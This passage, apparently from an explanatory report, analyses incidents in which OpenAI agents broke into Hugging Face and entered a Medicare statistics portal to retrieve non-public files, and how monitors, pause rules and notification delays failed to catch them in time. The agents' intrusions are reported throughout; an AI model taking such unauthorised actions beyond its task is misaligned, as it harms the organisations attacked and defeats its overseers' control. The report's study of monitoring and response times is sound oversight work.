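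More yields would have helped only if the monitor recognised what the agents were doing. About 276 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. A supervisor that suspended every agent once an hour would have met its bound throughout and given a monitor some 275 chances to intervene.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the days between the attack and its discovery therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

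OpenAI now expects staff who are paged about an alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Under the pause rule, the default on 27 June would have been to pause, assuming the alert was serious enough. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to a page.

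OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the company made it after it knew what to look for.

An earlier incident took much longer to discover. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Documents released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, show how slowly the information travelled:

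| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after a review of past runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the e-mail. | 84 |
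| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline. | 88 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* dates the access to 18 June, so it counts one more day before the e-mail.

A 30-minute yield bound would have paused the agent during the access or soon afterwards, but a monitor might well have let it continue. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have recognised the problem for weeks, and the government's systems missed it too. The official investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

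Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for taking so long to notify the government. On 16 September, six days after the e-mail, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Tom's Hardware noted that the Medicare case did not appear to be among them. The framework sets a slower reporting process for incidents that affect other organisations.

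The agency added a delay of its own by checking its inbox once a day. The e-mail arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday, and staff didn't see it until 2:12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later. Daily checks can be nearly 48 hours apart if one happens early in the day and the next happens late the following day. To guarantee that no message waits longer than a day, the agency would have to start each check within 24 hours of the last one.
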